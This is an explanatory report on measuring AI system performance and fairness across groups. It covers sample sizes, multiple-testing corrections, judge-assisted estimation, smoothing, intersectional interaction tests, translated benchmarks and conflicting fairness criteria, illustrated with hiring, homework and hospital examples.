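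The team then has to draw its cases at random within each group. Complaints and flagged conversations are easier to collect, but they aren't a random sample. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, simulated the problem with PRISM, a dataset of conversations in which users rated each reply from 1 to 100. They made replies that users had rejected about twice as likely to be picked as the others, then treated the result as a random sample. The estimates were moderately wrong. A bigger sample didn't reduce the error but did narrow the 95% intervals, so they contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

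The test software also has to be the same in every cell. In Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), three government institutes gave one model the same school maths problems and got scores more than five points apart. The gap came from differences in how their software extracted the answers and how long it let the model write. After the institutes fixed this, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. If one contractor tests the Spanish helper and another the Bengali one, a five-point gap between them could come entirely from the contractors' software.

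### How many cases each cell needs

For a success rate *p* measured on *n* random cases, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

If the helper succeeds 90% of the time and teachers rate 50 replies in a cell, the margin of error is about 8 points, so the supplier couldn't distinguish a cell at 90% from one at 83%. Halving the margin takes four times as many replies, because it shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

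| Cases per cell | Margin at 90% success | Cases for 60 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.3 points | 3,000 |
| 100 | 5.9 points | 6,000 |
| 200 | 4.2 points | 12,000 |
| 384 | 3.0 points | about 23,000 |
| 864 | 2.0 points | about 52,000 |

If a teacher needs five minutes per reply, achieving a 3-point margin in every cell takes about 1,900 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. The next version of the helper would take the same time again. Comparing two cells is harder still, because both estimates are uncertain. With 384 cases in each, the margin on the difference is 4.2 points.

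The supplier can still learn a good deal from the smallest sample in the table, 50 cases per cell, by combining cells. Each language then has 1,000 cases across its 20 cells, which gives a margin of 1.9 points. The margin for each of the five uses is 2.4 points. A sensible plan would be to report results by language, by use and by user group, one at a time, and add cases to the few cells where a failure would be serious.

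The formula is also unreliable in small samples. If all 50 replies in a cell are good, it gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the helper can never fail. The Wilson interval, which Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox uses for accuracy and similar measures, runs from 93% to 100% in that case. For 45 good replies out of 50, it runs from 79% to 96%, extending further below the observed 90% than above it. The bootstrap, another popular method, estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared methods in simulations and warns against bootstrap intervals for samples under 100. Arawjo's own software does not report any statistics on fewer than 15 cases.

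### Sixty tests and three false alarms

Testing each cell at the usual 5% level means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm in each. If the helper worked equally well everywhere, 60 tests would produce three false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 95%.

The Holm–Bonferroni correction, which Sutariya and Petersen use, keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. The team sorts the 60 *p*-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/60, the next with 0.05/59, and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value that exceeds its threshold. Only the cells with *p*-values earlier in the order count as different.

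This protection makes real problems harder to find. With 50 cases, a cell would have to fall about 14 points below the rest to pass the first step, compared with 8 points in a single uncorrected test. If the supplier had chosen six important cells in advance and tested only those, the threshold would be about 11 points. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the cells it flags, which suits a team that will check every flag on fresh cases. Whatever correction the team uses, a cell that isn't significantly worse may still be worse, especially with only 50 cases.

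### Stretching expert ratings with a judge

An LLM judge can score every reply for very little money, but it may be too generous, and more generous in one language than another. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a few expert ratings to measure the judge's error and remove it:

estimate = average judge score on all cases + average of (expert rating − judge score) on the cases experts rated

Suppose a cell contains 1,000 replies, and the judge passes 88% of them. Teachers rate a random sample of 50. They fail five replies that the judge passed and pass one that it failed. The judge's pass rate on the sample is therefore too high by 4 in 50, or 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the cell is 80%.

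The margin on this estimate is about 9.3 points, compared with 11.1 using teachers' ratings alone. Adding the judge narrowed the margin about as much as 20 more teacher ratings would have, a modest gain given that the judge agreed with teachers on 44 of 50 replies. PPI's main advantage is that it makes a biased judge safe to use, provided the team measures the bias separately in each cell.

Arawjo's simulations suggest it is a mistake to skip the correction when the judge agrees well with people, as researchers often do. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Presumably, this is because even a slight preference for one condition looks statistically significant when the judge's scores have little random noise. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo thinks a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its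 scores and human ratings is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2.

A variant of PPI multiplies the judge's contribution by a number estimated from the data. If the judge is useless, that number is near zero and the estimate depends almost entirely on the expert ratings. Kawano and colleagues point out that both PPI and this variant match estimators that survey researchers have used for decades.

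### Borrowing information from other cells

PPI still relies on each cell's own expert ratings, so small cells remain uncertain. Survey statisticians have the same difficulty when a national survey reaches only a handful of people in each town, and their solution is small-area estimation. In the standard model, which Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published in 1979 to estimate incomes in small places, the statistician first predicts each town's figure from things known about all towns. The final estimate is a compromise between the town's own survey result and this prediction:

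estimate = *w* × direct result + (1 − *w*) × prediction, where *w* = σ²/(σ² + *d*)

Here *d* is the squared standard error of the direct result, and σ is the standard deviation of the towns' true values around their predictions. When a town's direct result is precise, *w* is close to 1 and the prediction has little effect, but when that result is noisy, the estimate moves most of the way to the prediction, which statisticians call shrinkage.

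Kawano and colleagues combine the two methods in what they call prediction-powered smoothing. They first correct each cell's estimate with the tuned version of PPI and then shrink it towards a prediction. They use the judge's scores in both steps, because the judge's average score in each cell also goes into the prediction. An extended version accounts for how cells nest inside larger categories, so that a geometry cell would borrow more from algebra than from history.

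In their first test, Kawano and colleagues estimated how well Microsoft's language model phi-4 did on 34 types of task from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They already had its results on all 9,324 questions, so they could estimate from a 10% sample, about 27 questions per task type, and check the estimates against the full results. They repeated this 100 times. Instead of a judge, they used older models' results on the same questions. The share of older models that got a question right was a good predictor, but the answers of one small maths model were not.

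| Method | Typical error, good predictor | Typical error, poor predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample alone | 8.2 points | 8.2 points |
| PPI | 7.4 | 10.6 |
| Tuned PPI | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Prediction-powered smoothing | 6.1 | 7.5 |
| Smoothing with nested categories | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Getting from 8.2 to 5.9 points by sampling alone would take nearly twice as many questions. Plain PPI with the poor predictor was worse than using no predictor. Shrinking the estimates for all task types towards a common average added very little by itself. Most of the improvement came from predicting which task types would be hard.

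The second test used 68,371 rated replies from PRISM, divided into 63 cells by language model and type of conversation. The judge, gpt-5-nano, predicted individual ratings poorly, with a correlation of 0.40 (0.16 when squared), which is too low under Arawjo's rule. But its average scores for the cells had a correlation of 0.93 with users' average ratings, because its errors on individual replies largely cancelled out. With 6,837 user ratings, tuned PPI using this judge reduced the typical error only from 2.5 to 2.4 points on the 100-point scale. Smoothing with the judge and facts about each conversation, such as the length of the reply, reduced it to 1.5. A judge can therefore be good at predicting which cells are weak even if it does little to correct the estimate for a single cell.

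Nobody knows in advance which version of smoothing will work best, so Kawano and colleagues also designed a method for choosing one. It repeatedly sets aside a fifth of the ratings, estimates every cell from the rest, and compares the estimates with the ratings set aside. It then subtracts the part of the disagreement that comes from noise in the ratings. Over 100 samples, the method's error estimate was 1.07 times the true error, while ordinary cross-validation, which leaves out the subtraction, overstated the error fourfold.

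### How smoothing can hide a badly served group

For Bengali-speaking older pupils with dyslexia who use the essay feedback, teachers have rated about 48 replies, and the direct success rate is 0.78 with a standard error of 0.06. Results from the other cells predict 0.88, and cells differ from their predictions with a standard deviation of 0.04. The weight on the direct result is therefore 0.0016/(0.0016 + 0.0036) = 0.31, and the smoothed estimate is 0.31 × 0.78 + 0.69 × 0.88 = 0.85.

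If the direct result was low by bad luck, 0.85 is the better estimate. But suppose the helper really succeeds only 78% of the time for these pupils, and the supplier has promised to investigate any cell below 80%. The direct result would trigger an investigation, but the smoothed estimate wouldn't. The smoothed estimate would fall below 0.80 only if the direct result fell below 0.62, which would happen in fewer than one sample in 200. The smoothed estimate's 95% interval, from 0.784 to 0.914, also narrowly excludes the true rate of 0.78.

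This is expected behavior, because a 10-point shortfall is rare in the other cells and the model therefore treats this one as probable noise. Kawano and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing adds some bias to reduce random error, and that a wrong prediction does the most damage in small cells. In PRISM, the cells with the least data also had the least satisfied users. The researchers see this as an advantage, since smoothing narrowed the intervals most where monitoring may matter most. It is also a reason for caution, because the estimates for those cells relied most heavily on data from more satisfied users elsewhere. Their PRISM error figures weight each cell by its traffic, so a large mistake about a small group would barely affect them.

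A team can get most of the benefit and limit this risk by publishing the direct and smoothed estimates side by side and applying any safety minimum to the direct one. When the two disagree about whether a cell is acceptable, the team should collect more cases there. With 384 cases and the same direct result, the smoothed estimate in this example would drop to 0.80. Kawano and colleagues sampled each cell in proportion to its size, which leaves the smallest groups with the fewest cases. A supplier worried about those groups should give them a larger share of the sample.

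### When two disadvantages combine

Some people belong to two groups that a system treats badly. For example, the hiring assistant might recommend a call for 30% of younger men, 25% of younger women and 23% of older men. If the 5-point penalty for being a woman and the 7-point penalty for being older simply add up, it will recommend a call for 18% of older women. If it recommends a call for only 10% of them, older women face a further penalty of 8 points, which statisticians call an interaction.

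Many audits call a result intersectional whenever the combined group does worse than either group alone. But this can also happen when the two groups' disadvantages add together without interacting. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) examined how often auditors using this rule would mistake addition for interaction. They generated 10,000 fictional Indian people with six attributes (gender identity, age, sexual orientation, economic status, religion and caste) and had language models answer 82 questionnaire items about each person's personality and mood. They tested all 738 pairs of attribute values shared by at least 50 people.

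Their test, the Additive Intersectional Screen, first fits a regression in which every attribute value has its own effect and no two values interact. It then measures how far each subgroup's average answers lie from the regression's prediction. It builds 2,000 artificial datasets to find out how large a distance chance alone could produce. Each dataset keeps the predicted answers but randomly flips the signs of the differences between the actual and predicted answers, which preserves the separate effects of gender or caste and cancels out any interaction. The test flags a subgroup if its standardised distance is larger than the maximum standardised distance in at least 95% of the artificial datasets.

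Audits more often make their comparison by shuffling identity labels among people. This removes the interactions but also the separate effects of gender and caste, so real data with purely additive biases look unusual by comparison. In simulated data with no interactions, the common rule with shuffled labels wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 subgroups, while the new test flagged 0.09. When the researchers added real interactions, the new test found 84% of them, while the common rule found 32%, even with the researchers' own comparison in place of shuffling.

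Across the 13 open models the researchers audited, the new test flagged 3.0% of subgroups on average and the common rule flagged 7.1%, with little overlap. In every model, the strongest interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation, but they were small in practical terms. A typical model gave a queer transgender person 0.28 fewer points on a 21-point anxiety scale than the separate effects of the two labels would predict. Only about half of the flagged subgroups were flagged again in a fresh sample, and some effects changed direction when the researchers reworded the prompts.

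The main test also missed an interaction between caste and economic status, because 47 combinations of the two had too few people. The researchers checked one of these combinations directly by taking the same fictional people and changing only two labels, from Brahmin to Dalit and from rich to poor working class. They found an interaction in 12 of the 13 models. A team that particularly cares about one small combination should probably test it this way instead of relying on a large sample to include enough people in it.

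In simulated datasets where answers were whole numbers on a short scale, as questionnaire answers are, the screen raised a false alarm 20% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The size of an interaction also depends on whether effects are assumed to add or multiply. If each disadvantage multiplied the hiring assistant's call rate instead of subtracting from it, the predicted rate for older women would be 19% instead of 18%.

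More importantly, a subgroup that passes the interaction test can still be the worst treated. If older women are called 18% of the time, there is no interaction, but they are still 12 percentage points behind younger men. The company can use the test to learn whether fixing the two separate biases would be enough, but it needs each subgroup's success rate to find out who is worst off.

### What a gap between groups can mean

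Evaluators who find a convincing gap between groups still have to explain it, because some metrics can differ between groups even when the model's error rates don't. For example, 54% of the alarms from Flag A, the more sensitive of the two self-harm flags, were right on the crisis line, but only 5% were right in the school. Its false-positive and false-negative rates were the same in both places, and only the base rate differed. Evaluators therefore shouldn't use precision or F1 alone to compare groups with different base rates.

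Sutariya and Petersen found that the accuracy of a skin lesion classifier differed significantly between patient groups, apparently because cancer was more common in some of them, but the differences in AUC were not significant. Their chest X-ray model identified scans that showed no disease. The share of abnormal scans it correctly recognized as abnormal differed by race, but AUC again didn't. The model ranked patients about equally well in each group, but using the same threshold for every group produced different balances of errors.

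The groups may also differ in their mix of cases. Suppose a radiology summariser is right on 95% of short reports and 75% of long ones, whoever the patient is. It would score 91% at a hospital where 80% of reports are short, and 83% at one where 40% are. The 8-point gap comes entirely from the mix of reports.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model usually performs unequally across groups. Suppose everyone in one group has a 5% risk of a disease and everyone in another has a 40% risk. The most accurate model would predict "healthy" for everyone, and would be wrong for 5% of the first group and 40% of the second. More data from the second group won't reduce its error rate unless the data include something new about each patient.

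To check whether case mix explains a gap, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to match one group's mix, then compare the reweighted score with the group's own score. In the hospital example, this would mean giving long reports more weight until they made up 60% of the total. The reweighted score would be 83%, the same as the second hospital's, so the mix of reports would explain the gap. If the second hospital had scored lower, the mix would not fully explain it.

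This works only if the team controls for the right variables. In simulations, Pfohl and colleagues varied how the groups differed and tried controlling for the model's inputs, the true outcome and the model's risk score.

- Matching the inputs removed the gap when the groups had different inputs but the same inputs led to the same outcomes in both. It generally failed when an unmeasured factor gave similar-looking people in the two groups different outcomes.
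- Matching the outcome worked only when the condition was more common in one group but looked the same in both, and only if the model didn't know which group a person belonged to.
- Matching the risk score removed the gap when the scores were equally well calibrated in each group. Models that knew each person's group generally met this condition.

The researchers also used American census data, where nobody knows the true causes. Differences in the inputs explained much of the gap between racial and ethnic groups for a model predicting whether someone earned more than $50,000, but generally not for a model predicting who had public health insurance. Knowing a person's group improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group, so the other inputs left out something relevant.

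Selection is harder to deal with. A hospital may learn whether a follow-up was urgent only if the patient came back, and patients from a distant district may come back only when they are very ill. In another simulation, a model stayed accurate for the full population when inclusion in the data depended only on the inputs, but when inclusion depended on both outcome and group, the risk scores were wrong by different amounts in different groups. The data alone can't reveal this error because the people who would show it are missing, so the team has to find out how cases got into its dataset.

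A gap can still be harmful after it has been explained. A summariser that was useless on every long report would pass the reweighting check, because it would be equally useless on them at both hospitals. Patients at the second hospital, which has more long reports, would still get worse summaries on average. Whether that is unfair is a separate question.

### The same test in another language

Comparing groups makes sense only if the test measures the same thing in each. Psychologists call this measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) gives the definition that Meredith proposed in 1993:

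F(*X* | ξ, *g*) = F(*X* | ξ)

Here *X* is the score, ξ the true level of the property and *g* the group. For people or systems with the same true level, the distribution of scores must not depend on the group. If translating a maths question into Bengali makes it ambiguous, a helper that is equally good at maths in both languages will score lower in Bengali, and the supplier may try to fix its maths instead of the question.

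*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) looks for this problem in translated benchmarks. Item response theory gives every question a difficulty *b* and every model an ability θ. In the theory's simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − *b*)). A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0. If translation raises the difficulty to 1, the same model's chance drops to 50%.

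In one study, about 100 open models attempted 250 maths problems in 11 languages and 400 general-knowledge questions in seven. Translation changed which questions were hardest. For maths, agreement on the order of difficulty across all the languages was only 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical. The correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but 0.19 between French and Telugu. Some questions kept almost the same rank in every language, while others moved through most of the ranking. The ranks of science questions varied less than the rest, probably because their content depends less on language.

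To find the questions responsible, Dhar and colleagues used the steadiest quarter of the questions as an anchor for measuring how much harder a language is overall. Any other question that becomes harder or easier than expected from the anchor has what psychologists call differential item functioning, and a native speaker should review it. They traced the instability to particular questions rather than to whole languages, so a small team may be able to repair a translated test without replacing it.

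The test procedure can also favour one language. In the 2024 exercise by the safety institutes, the American team gave the model worked examples in English before questions in all fourteen languages. In its account of the exercise, the Singapore AI Safety Institute suggests using examples in each language next time and working with native speakers.

An American exam keeps its American content even when it is translated perfectly. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ran 29 models on machine translations of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam written in English, and on tests that people had written in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian and Lithuanian. The translated exam and a set of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams ranked about 95% of pairs of models in the same order and had the same top five. The translated exam and questions about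 Swedish people and events ranked only about 75% of pairs in the same order.

Strong models do well on nearly everything, so some of this agreement may reflect general ability rather than similarity between the tests. Thellmann and colleagues tested whether a model's translated score helped predict its local score after accounting for the model's size and how well it read the language. It clearly did for four of the seven local tests. The evidence was weaker for two, including the Danish citizenship test, and the translated score did not significantly improve prediction for the questions about Sweden. Those questions were the only ones without multiple-choice answers, so the format may be partly responsible.

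An earlier and broader comparison helps explain when translation is good enough. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, had native speakers of 31 languages write 500 questions each about locally relevant topics, and also had the English questions translated into the other 30. For a single model and language, scores on the two kinds of question differed by as much as 22 points. Yet the ranking of the 11 models was the same. The supplier could use a translated test to choose the best of several models, but not to decide whether the chosen model works well enough in Bengali. (The models are old now, so the size of the differences may have changed.)

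*The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) reports that scores on locally written tests correlated more strongly with local people's judgements (0.68) than scores on translated tests did (0.47).

Local tests have the opposite weakness, because they may not be equally hard. Tagalog had the second-highest average score in *MultiLoKo*, and Hupkes and Bogoychev suspect that the people who wrote the Tagalog questions made them easier. A supplier that compared Tagalog with Bengali on these scores could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Hupkes and Bogoychev partly addressed this problem by translating the local questions into English and testing the models again. Bengali rose from 26th place to fourth when the questions were in English, which suggests that its questions weren't unusually hard and that the models' Bengali was the larger problem.

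The homework supplier therefore needs both kinds of test. It can compare languages using a shared set of translated questions, with the unstable ones repaired or removed. To check whether the helper is good enough for Bengali pupils, it needs questions that Bengali teachers write from their own curriculum, and it should judge that score against the minimum it sets for Bengali rather than against the English score.

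## Choosing fairness and harm measures for each use

The hiring assistant discussed earlier recommends 30% of younger men for a call but only 18% of older women. If the company has ruled out chance and case mix as explanations, whether the gap is unfair depends on what the company owes its applicants. Researchers have turned several possible answers into group fairness criteria, each of which requires some rate to be the same in every group.

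### Three rates that could be equal

Demographic parity, or equal selection rates, means that the assistant recommends the same share of each group. This makes most sense when nobody has a trustworthy record of who deserved the benefit. If the company's record of "good hires" comes from managers who rarely hired older women, checking the assistant against that record would only measure how well it repeats their choices.

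Equal error rates, or equalized odds, means that a model overlooks suitable applicants at the same rate in every group and recommends unsuitable ones at the same rate in every group. It suits uses where the correct answer can be reliably established and a mistake harms the person the output is about. In the hospital, a second reader can establish whether a radiology report called for an urgent follow-up, and summaries should include needed follow-ups at the same rate for every group of patients.

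Equal predictive value means a positive result is equally likely to be right in each group. It matters when someone has to act on the result without knowing much else. If self-harm flags are right half the time for one group of callers and a tenth of the time for another, counsellors may learn to take the second group's flags less seriously, including the correct ones.

### Impact ratios

Auditors usually check selection rates with an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. For older women, the ratio is 18/30, or 0.60. A common rule of thumb is that the ratio should be at least 0.80. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues use this threshold as their example of a rule that targets a model's outputs.

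The ratio depends on how the company divides its applicants. With the earlier rates of 25% for younger women and 23% for older men, and four groups of the same size, the ratio for women compared with men is 0.81, which passes. For older compared with younger applicants it is 0.75. Only the combined groups reveal the 0.60, which is a good reason to do as MIND Interview did in the Singapore pilot and calculate ratios for combined groups too. (In small groups the ratio is also very noisy.)

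An impact ratio doesn't measure whether applicants are suitable, so the company could reach 1.0 by picking older women at random. It can also miss unfairness to individuals. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) matched 500 CVs with suitable job advertisements and asked language models whether to accept or reject each applicant, then asked again after adding a few words about the applicant's identity, such as "Arab female". Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision in 9.1% of cases and the small open model Llama 3.2 1B in 37%. If adding an identity turns ten rejections into acceptances and ten acceptances into rejections, the selection rate stays the same even though the label changed the result for 20 people.

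### Why the criteria conflict

A company may want to satisfy all three criteria at once. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and half of the applicants in Group A are suitable but only a fifth in Group B. The assistant recommends 80% of the suitable applicants in each group, and 80% of the applicants it recommends from each group are suitable.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
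| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable and recommended | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable and recommended | 100 | 40 |
| Share of recommendations that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of suitable applicants overlooked | 20% | 20% |
| Share of unsuitable applicants recommended | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

The false-positive rates differ because 100 is a fifth of Group A's 500 unsuitable applicants, while 40 is a twentieth of Group B's 800. No adjustment to the assistant can avoid this if the other two rates stay as they are. Correct recommendations make up *p*(1 − FNR) of all applicants, where *p* is the base rate. If PPV is the share of recommendations that are right, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong recommendations for each right one. Dividing the wrong ones by the share of unsuitable applicants, 1 − *p*, gives

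FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups, the false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for Group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for Group B. The two rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal or the assistant never recommends an unsuitable person.

The company can equalise the error rates by recommending 160 unsuitable people from Group B instead of 40, but then only half of that group's recommendations are right. If it recommends 500 people from each group to equalise selection rates, at most 40% of Group B's recommendations can be right. The company can't decide which of these to prefer by collecting more data. The company should still question the base rates, because Group B may contain more than 200 good applicants if biased managers decided who counted as suitable.

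### What may justify a difference

Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, offer a way to choose. They ask what harm or benefit the system distributes, which facts about a person are morally arbitrary, and which are morally decisive, meaning that they can justify different treatment. A system is fair if people who are alike in the decisive facts face the same distribution of harm or benefit, whatever their arbitrary ones:

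F(*b* | *s*, *d*) = F(*b* | *s*′, *d*)

Here *b* is the harm or benefit, *d* the decisive facts, and *s* and *s*′ any two sets of arbitrary facts. If the benefit is a recommendation, the formula requires equal selection rates when nothing is decisive and equal error rates when actual suitability is decisive. To get equal predictive value, the company would treat the recommendation as *d* and whether the person proves suitable as *b*.

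The same questions apply to free text, where nobody is selected or rejected. The homework helper might harm a pupil by oversimplifying an explanation. The pupil's ethnicity is arbitrary, but what the pupil already knows is decisive, so the supplier should compare explanations given to pupils at the same level. An attribute can also be arbitrary for one part of a text and decisive for another. For example, a patient's sex shouldn't affect how clearly a hospital summary mentions a follow-up, but it can properly affect whether the summary discusses pregnancy.

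Existing measures often contain unstated answers to these questions. Truong and colleagues examined three widely used measures of stereotyping. One counts words that mark a group as unusual, one compares the sentiment of text about different groups, and one scores the emotional vocabulary of such text. All three treat every difference between groups as unjustified. Two of them do this even for occupations, though occupation can be a good reason for a story's mood to differ. The three measures also use scales that can't be compared, so a team that runs all of them can't tell which result is worst.

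The hardest cases arise when a decisive fact is closely linked to an arbitrary one. Paying for a subscription might seem to justify better service, but it also depends on family income. Truong and colleagues suggest either weakening the link or limiting how much difference the decisive fact can justify. For example, they think proficiency in a system's main language can reasonably affect access to language-specific services but shouldn't be a barrier to essential functions. The Bengali-speaking pupils' school would still have to decide which functions are essential.

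### Can one model be fair in every use?

Alexandra Chouldechova and Jon Kleinberg's team had already shown that fairness criteria can conflict with one another. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) accept this and argue, in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, that a general-purpose language model can't be fair across all its uses, even by a single nontrivial measure. Their argument depends on some of its premises much more than on others.

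The premise about training data concerns fairness through unawareness, the idea that a system is fair if it never sees sensitive attributes. A bank can delete the gender column from a table of borrowers, but a developer can't do the equivalent for text collected from the internet, because gender, age and origin affect nearly every sentence. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a story in which Alice, who grew up in Portugal, has an easy time on a trip to South America. Removing "Portugal" would also remove the hint that she went to Brazil and already spoke the language. Models can also guess personal characteristics from how somebody writes.

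This rules out unawareness as an easy way to certify a model, but unawareness was never a good guarantee of fairness. When couples complained that Apple's credit card gave wives much lower limits than their husbands, the bank replied that it didn't use gender in its decisions. A model with access to a person's gender can still have equal error rates for men and women, so the premise leaves open whether a model is fair.

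Fairness measures can also cover the people whose work a model uses. A search engine can be fair to websites by giving them comparable exposure, but a chatbot that explains how to roast coffee beans may not send readers to any website. Comparing exposure is then useless for judging the chatbot's fairness, though it could be useful if the chatbot linked to its sources.

The premise about many populations and uses is the strongest. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Lechner and co-authors that no nontrivial model can be fair for every mix of people it might be used on. Flag A had this problem, since with the same error rates its alarms were far less reliable in the school than on the crisis line. The result rules out fairness everywhere for one fixed rule. But a language model can follow different instructions in different products, and each customer can set its own threshold, so the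 result doesn't show that every deployment must be unfair.

One use may also require a model to ignore information that another use needs. A lender may want a model to ignore gender, while somebody writing an email about sexism at work needs the model to understand it. Anthis and colleagues conclude that developers would have to alter the model "with surgical precision" for each task, which they call infeasible with the methods of 2024. Later methods could make it feasible. The lender could also remove names and pronouns from applications before giving them to the model, although other clues to gender would remain.

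Newer evidence suggests that one correction won't suit every group. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models on questions about people described by race and class, or by race and gender. When the text contained enough information to answer, the models were more accurate on race and class questions if the right answer fitted a stereotype, but five of the six were more accurate on race and gender questions if the right answer contradicted one. Training these models to lean away from stereotypes might reduce the first problem and worsen the second.

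The number of combinations mainly makes it hard to certify that a model is fair. Twenty uses in ten countries, with ten groups to check in each, already require 2,000 comparisons, and customers invent new uses every week. Nobody can test every combination, but a model could still be fair in an untested use.

The last premise is that a system built from fair parts can be unfair. Suppose two screening models each pass 50 of 100 applicants from both groups, and an applicant needs to pass both. If the models pass mostly the same people in Group A but mostly different people in Group B, 40 applicants might get through from Group A and only 10 from Group B. Each model has an impact ratio of 1.0, but together they have a ratio of 0.25. The company therefore can't infer from certificates for the parts that its product is fair, but it can test the finished product. Anthis and colleagues even suggest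 that adding a second model to correct the first might help.

The paper's title is therefore stronger than its argument. The argument rules out a single unchanged rule that is fair to every population and a certificate that covers every use, but it leaves open the possibility of a model that is acceptably fair, by a suitable measure, in each place where people use it. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't develop their claims mathematically, that new frameworks might avoid the difficulties, and that nobody has measured how far a model can satisfy the criteria.

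Their proposals fit this narrower reading. They want developers to share information about how people really use their models and how the models respond. They want evaluators to test particular uses and likely harms instead of relying on "trick tests", such as whether a model resolves gendered pronouns correctly. To cover more uses than people can check by hand, they suggest LLM judges with fairness rubrics and simulated users. They warn that a model enforcing fairness could reinforce its own blind spots. The finding that some LLM judges mostly ignored altered safety policies gives that warning some support.

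Raman and colleagues also think that "debiasing" a general-purpose model is impossible. For example, a model trained to avoid racist language might no longer be able to find clauses in old property deeds that excluded people by race. They propose dividing the work between model suppliers and deployers. Suppliers would disclose which firms use their models and pay for research into how biases carry over to later versions. Deployers would disclose how they use and personalise the system, collect information about users' social groups, and run several kinds of evaluation before and after launch. Because information about social groups could endanger some people, such as non-citizens, deployers would collect as little of it as possible and store it separately.

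Raman and colleagues prefer these duties to enforcing outcomes such as an 80% impact ratio. This is reasonable for a supplier that doesn't know what its customers are doing. It is less convincing for the company with the hiring assistant, which knows what the system is for and can calculate the ratio from its own records.

### Does fairness in one use predict fairness in another?

If fairness carried over from one use to another, a developer could test a few uses and assume the rest were similar. Mekky and colleagues tested whether it does, running eight models that are now old on 12 datasets from nine fields. They used existing bias tests where they could and adapted five other datasets by adding identity cues. They then sorted the fields by how much harm a biased answer could do.

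| Severity | Weight | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 3 | Medicine (2), mental health (2), law, hiring |
| Moderate | 2 | Education, film recommendations, translation |
| Mild | 1 | News summaries, general chatbots (2) |

Each dataset has its own measure, such as the share of hiring decisions that change. To put them on one scale, the researchers calculated *z*, the number of standard deviations by which a model's bias exceeded the average of the eight models, and gave the model a score of 1/(1 + e^*z*). A score of 0.5 is average, and a higher score means less bias. The overall score is the weighted average of the 12 results, multiplied by 100.

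| Model | Hiring | Law | Mental health (CAMS dataset) | Education | Films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| o4-mini | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.16 |

No model does well everywhere. GPT-4.1 has the best score of the eight models on films and the worst on this mental health dataset. Mekky and colleagues conclude that bias doesn't transfer predictably between fields, but they don't calculate correlations, and their published scores suggest a more mixed pattern. Across the eight models, hiring scores correlate at 0.88 with scores on BBQ, a general test of stereotypes, and at −0.88 with scores in law. The correlation is only 0.09 between the two medical datasets and 0.10 between the two mental health datasets.

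The tests may therefore disagree as much because they measure different things as because they cover different fields. One medical dataset changes the patient's gender and ethnicity, while the other adds misleading hints, such as the patient's own guess at the diagnosis. Eight models are also too few to estimate the correlations precisely. Developers still need to test each new use, but they shouldn't assume that one dataset represents a whole field.

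A measure of the gaps between groups also gives a good score to a model that performs equally badly for every group. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.75 in law and GPT-4.1 only 0.33, because the Llama model's results differed less between groups. But with cases grouped by the state being sued, the Llama model's average F1 was 12.3%, while GPT-4.1 averaged 60.2% and reached 53.8% even for the group it served worst. Evaluators should therefore report the result for the worst-served group alongside the gap.

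Scores relative to other models also can't serve as a standard for release, because they depend on which models are compared. GPT-4.1-mini changed 11.2% of its hiring decisions and scored 0.67. Without the three Llama models in the comparison, the same decisions would have scored 0.53.

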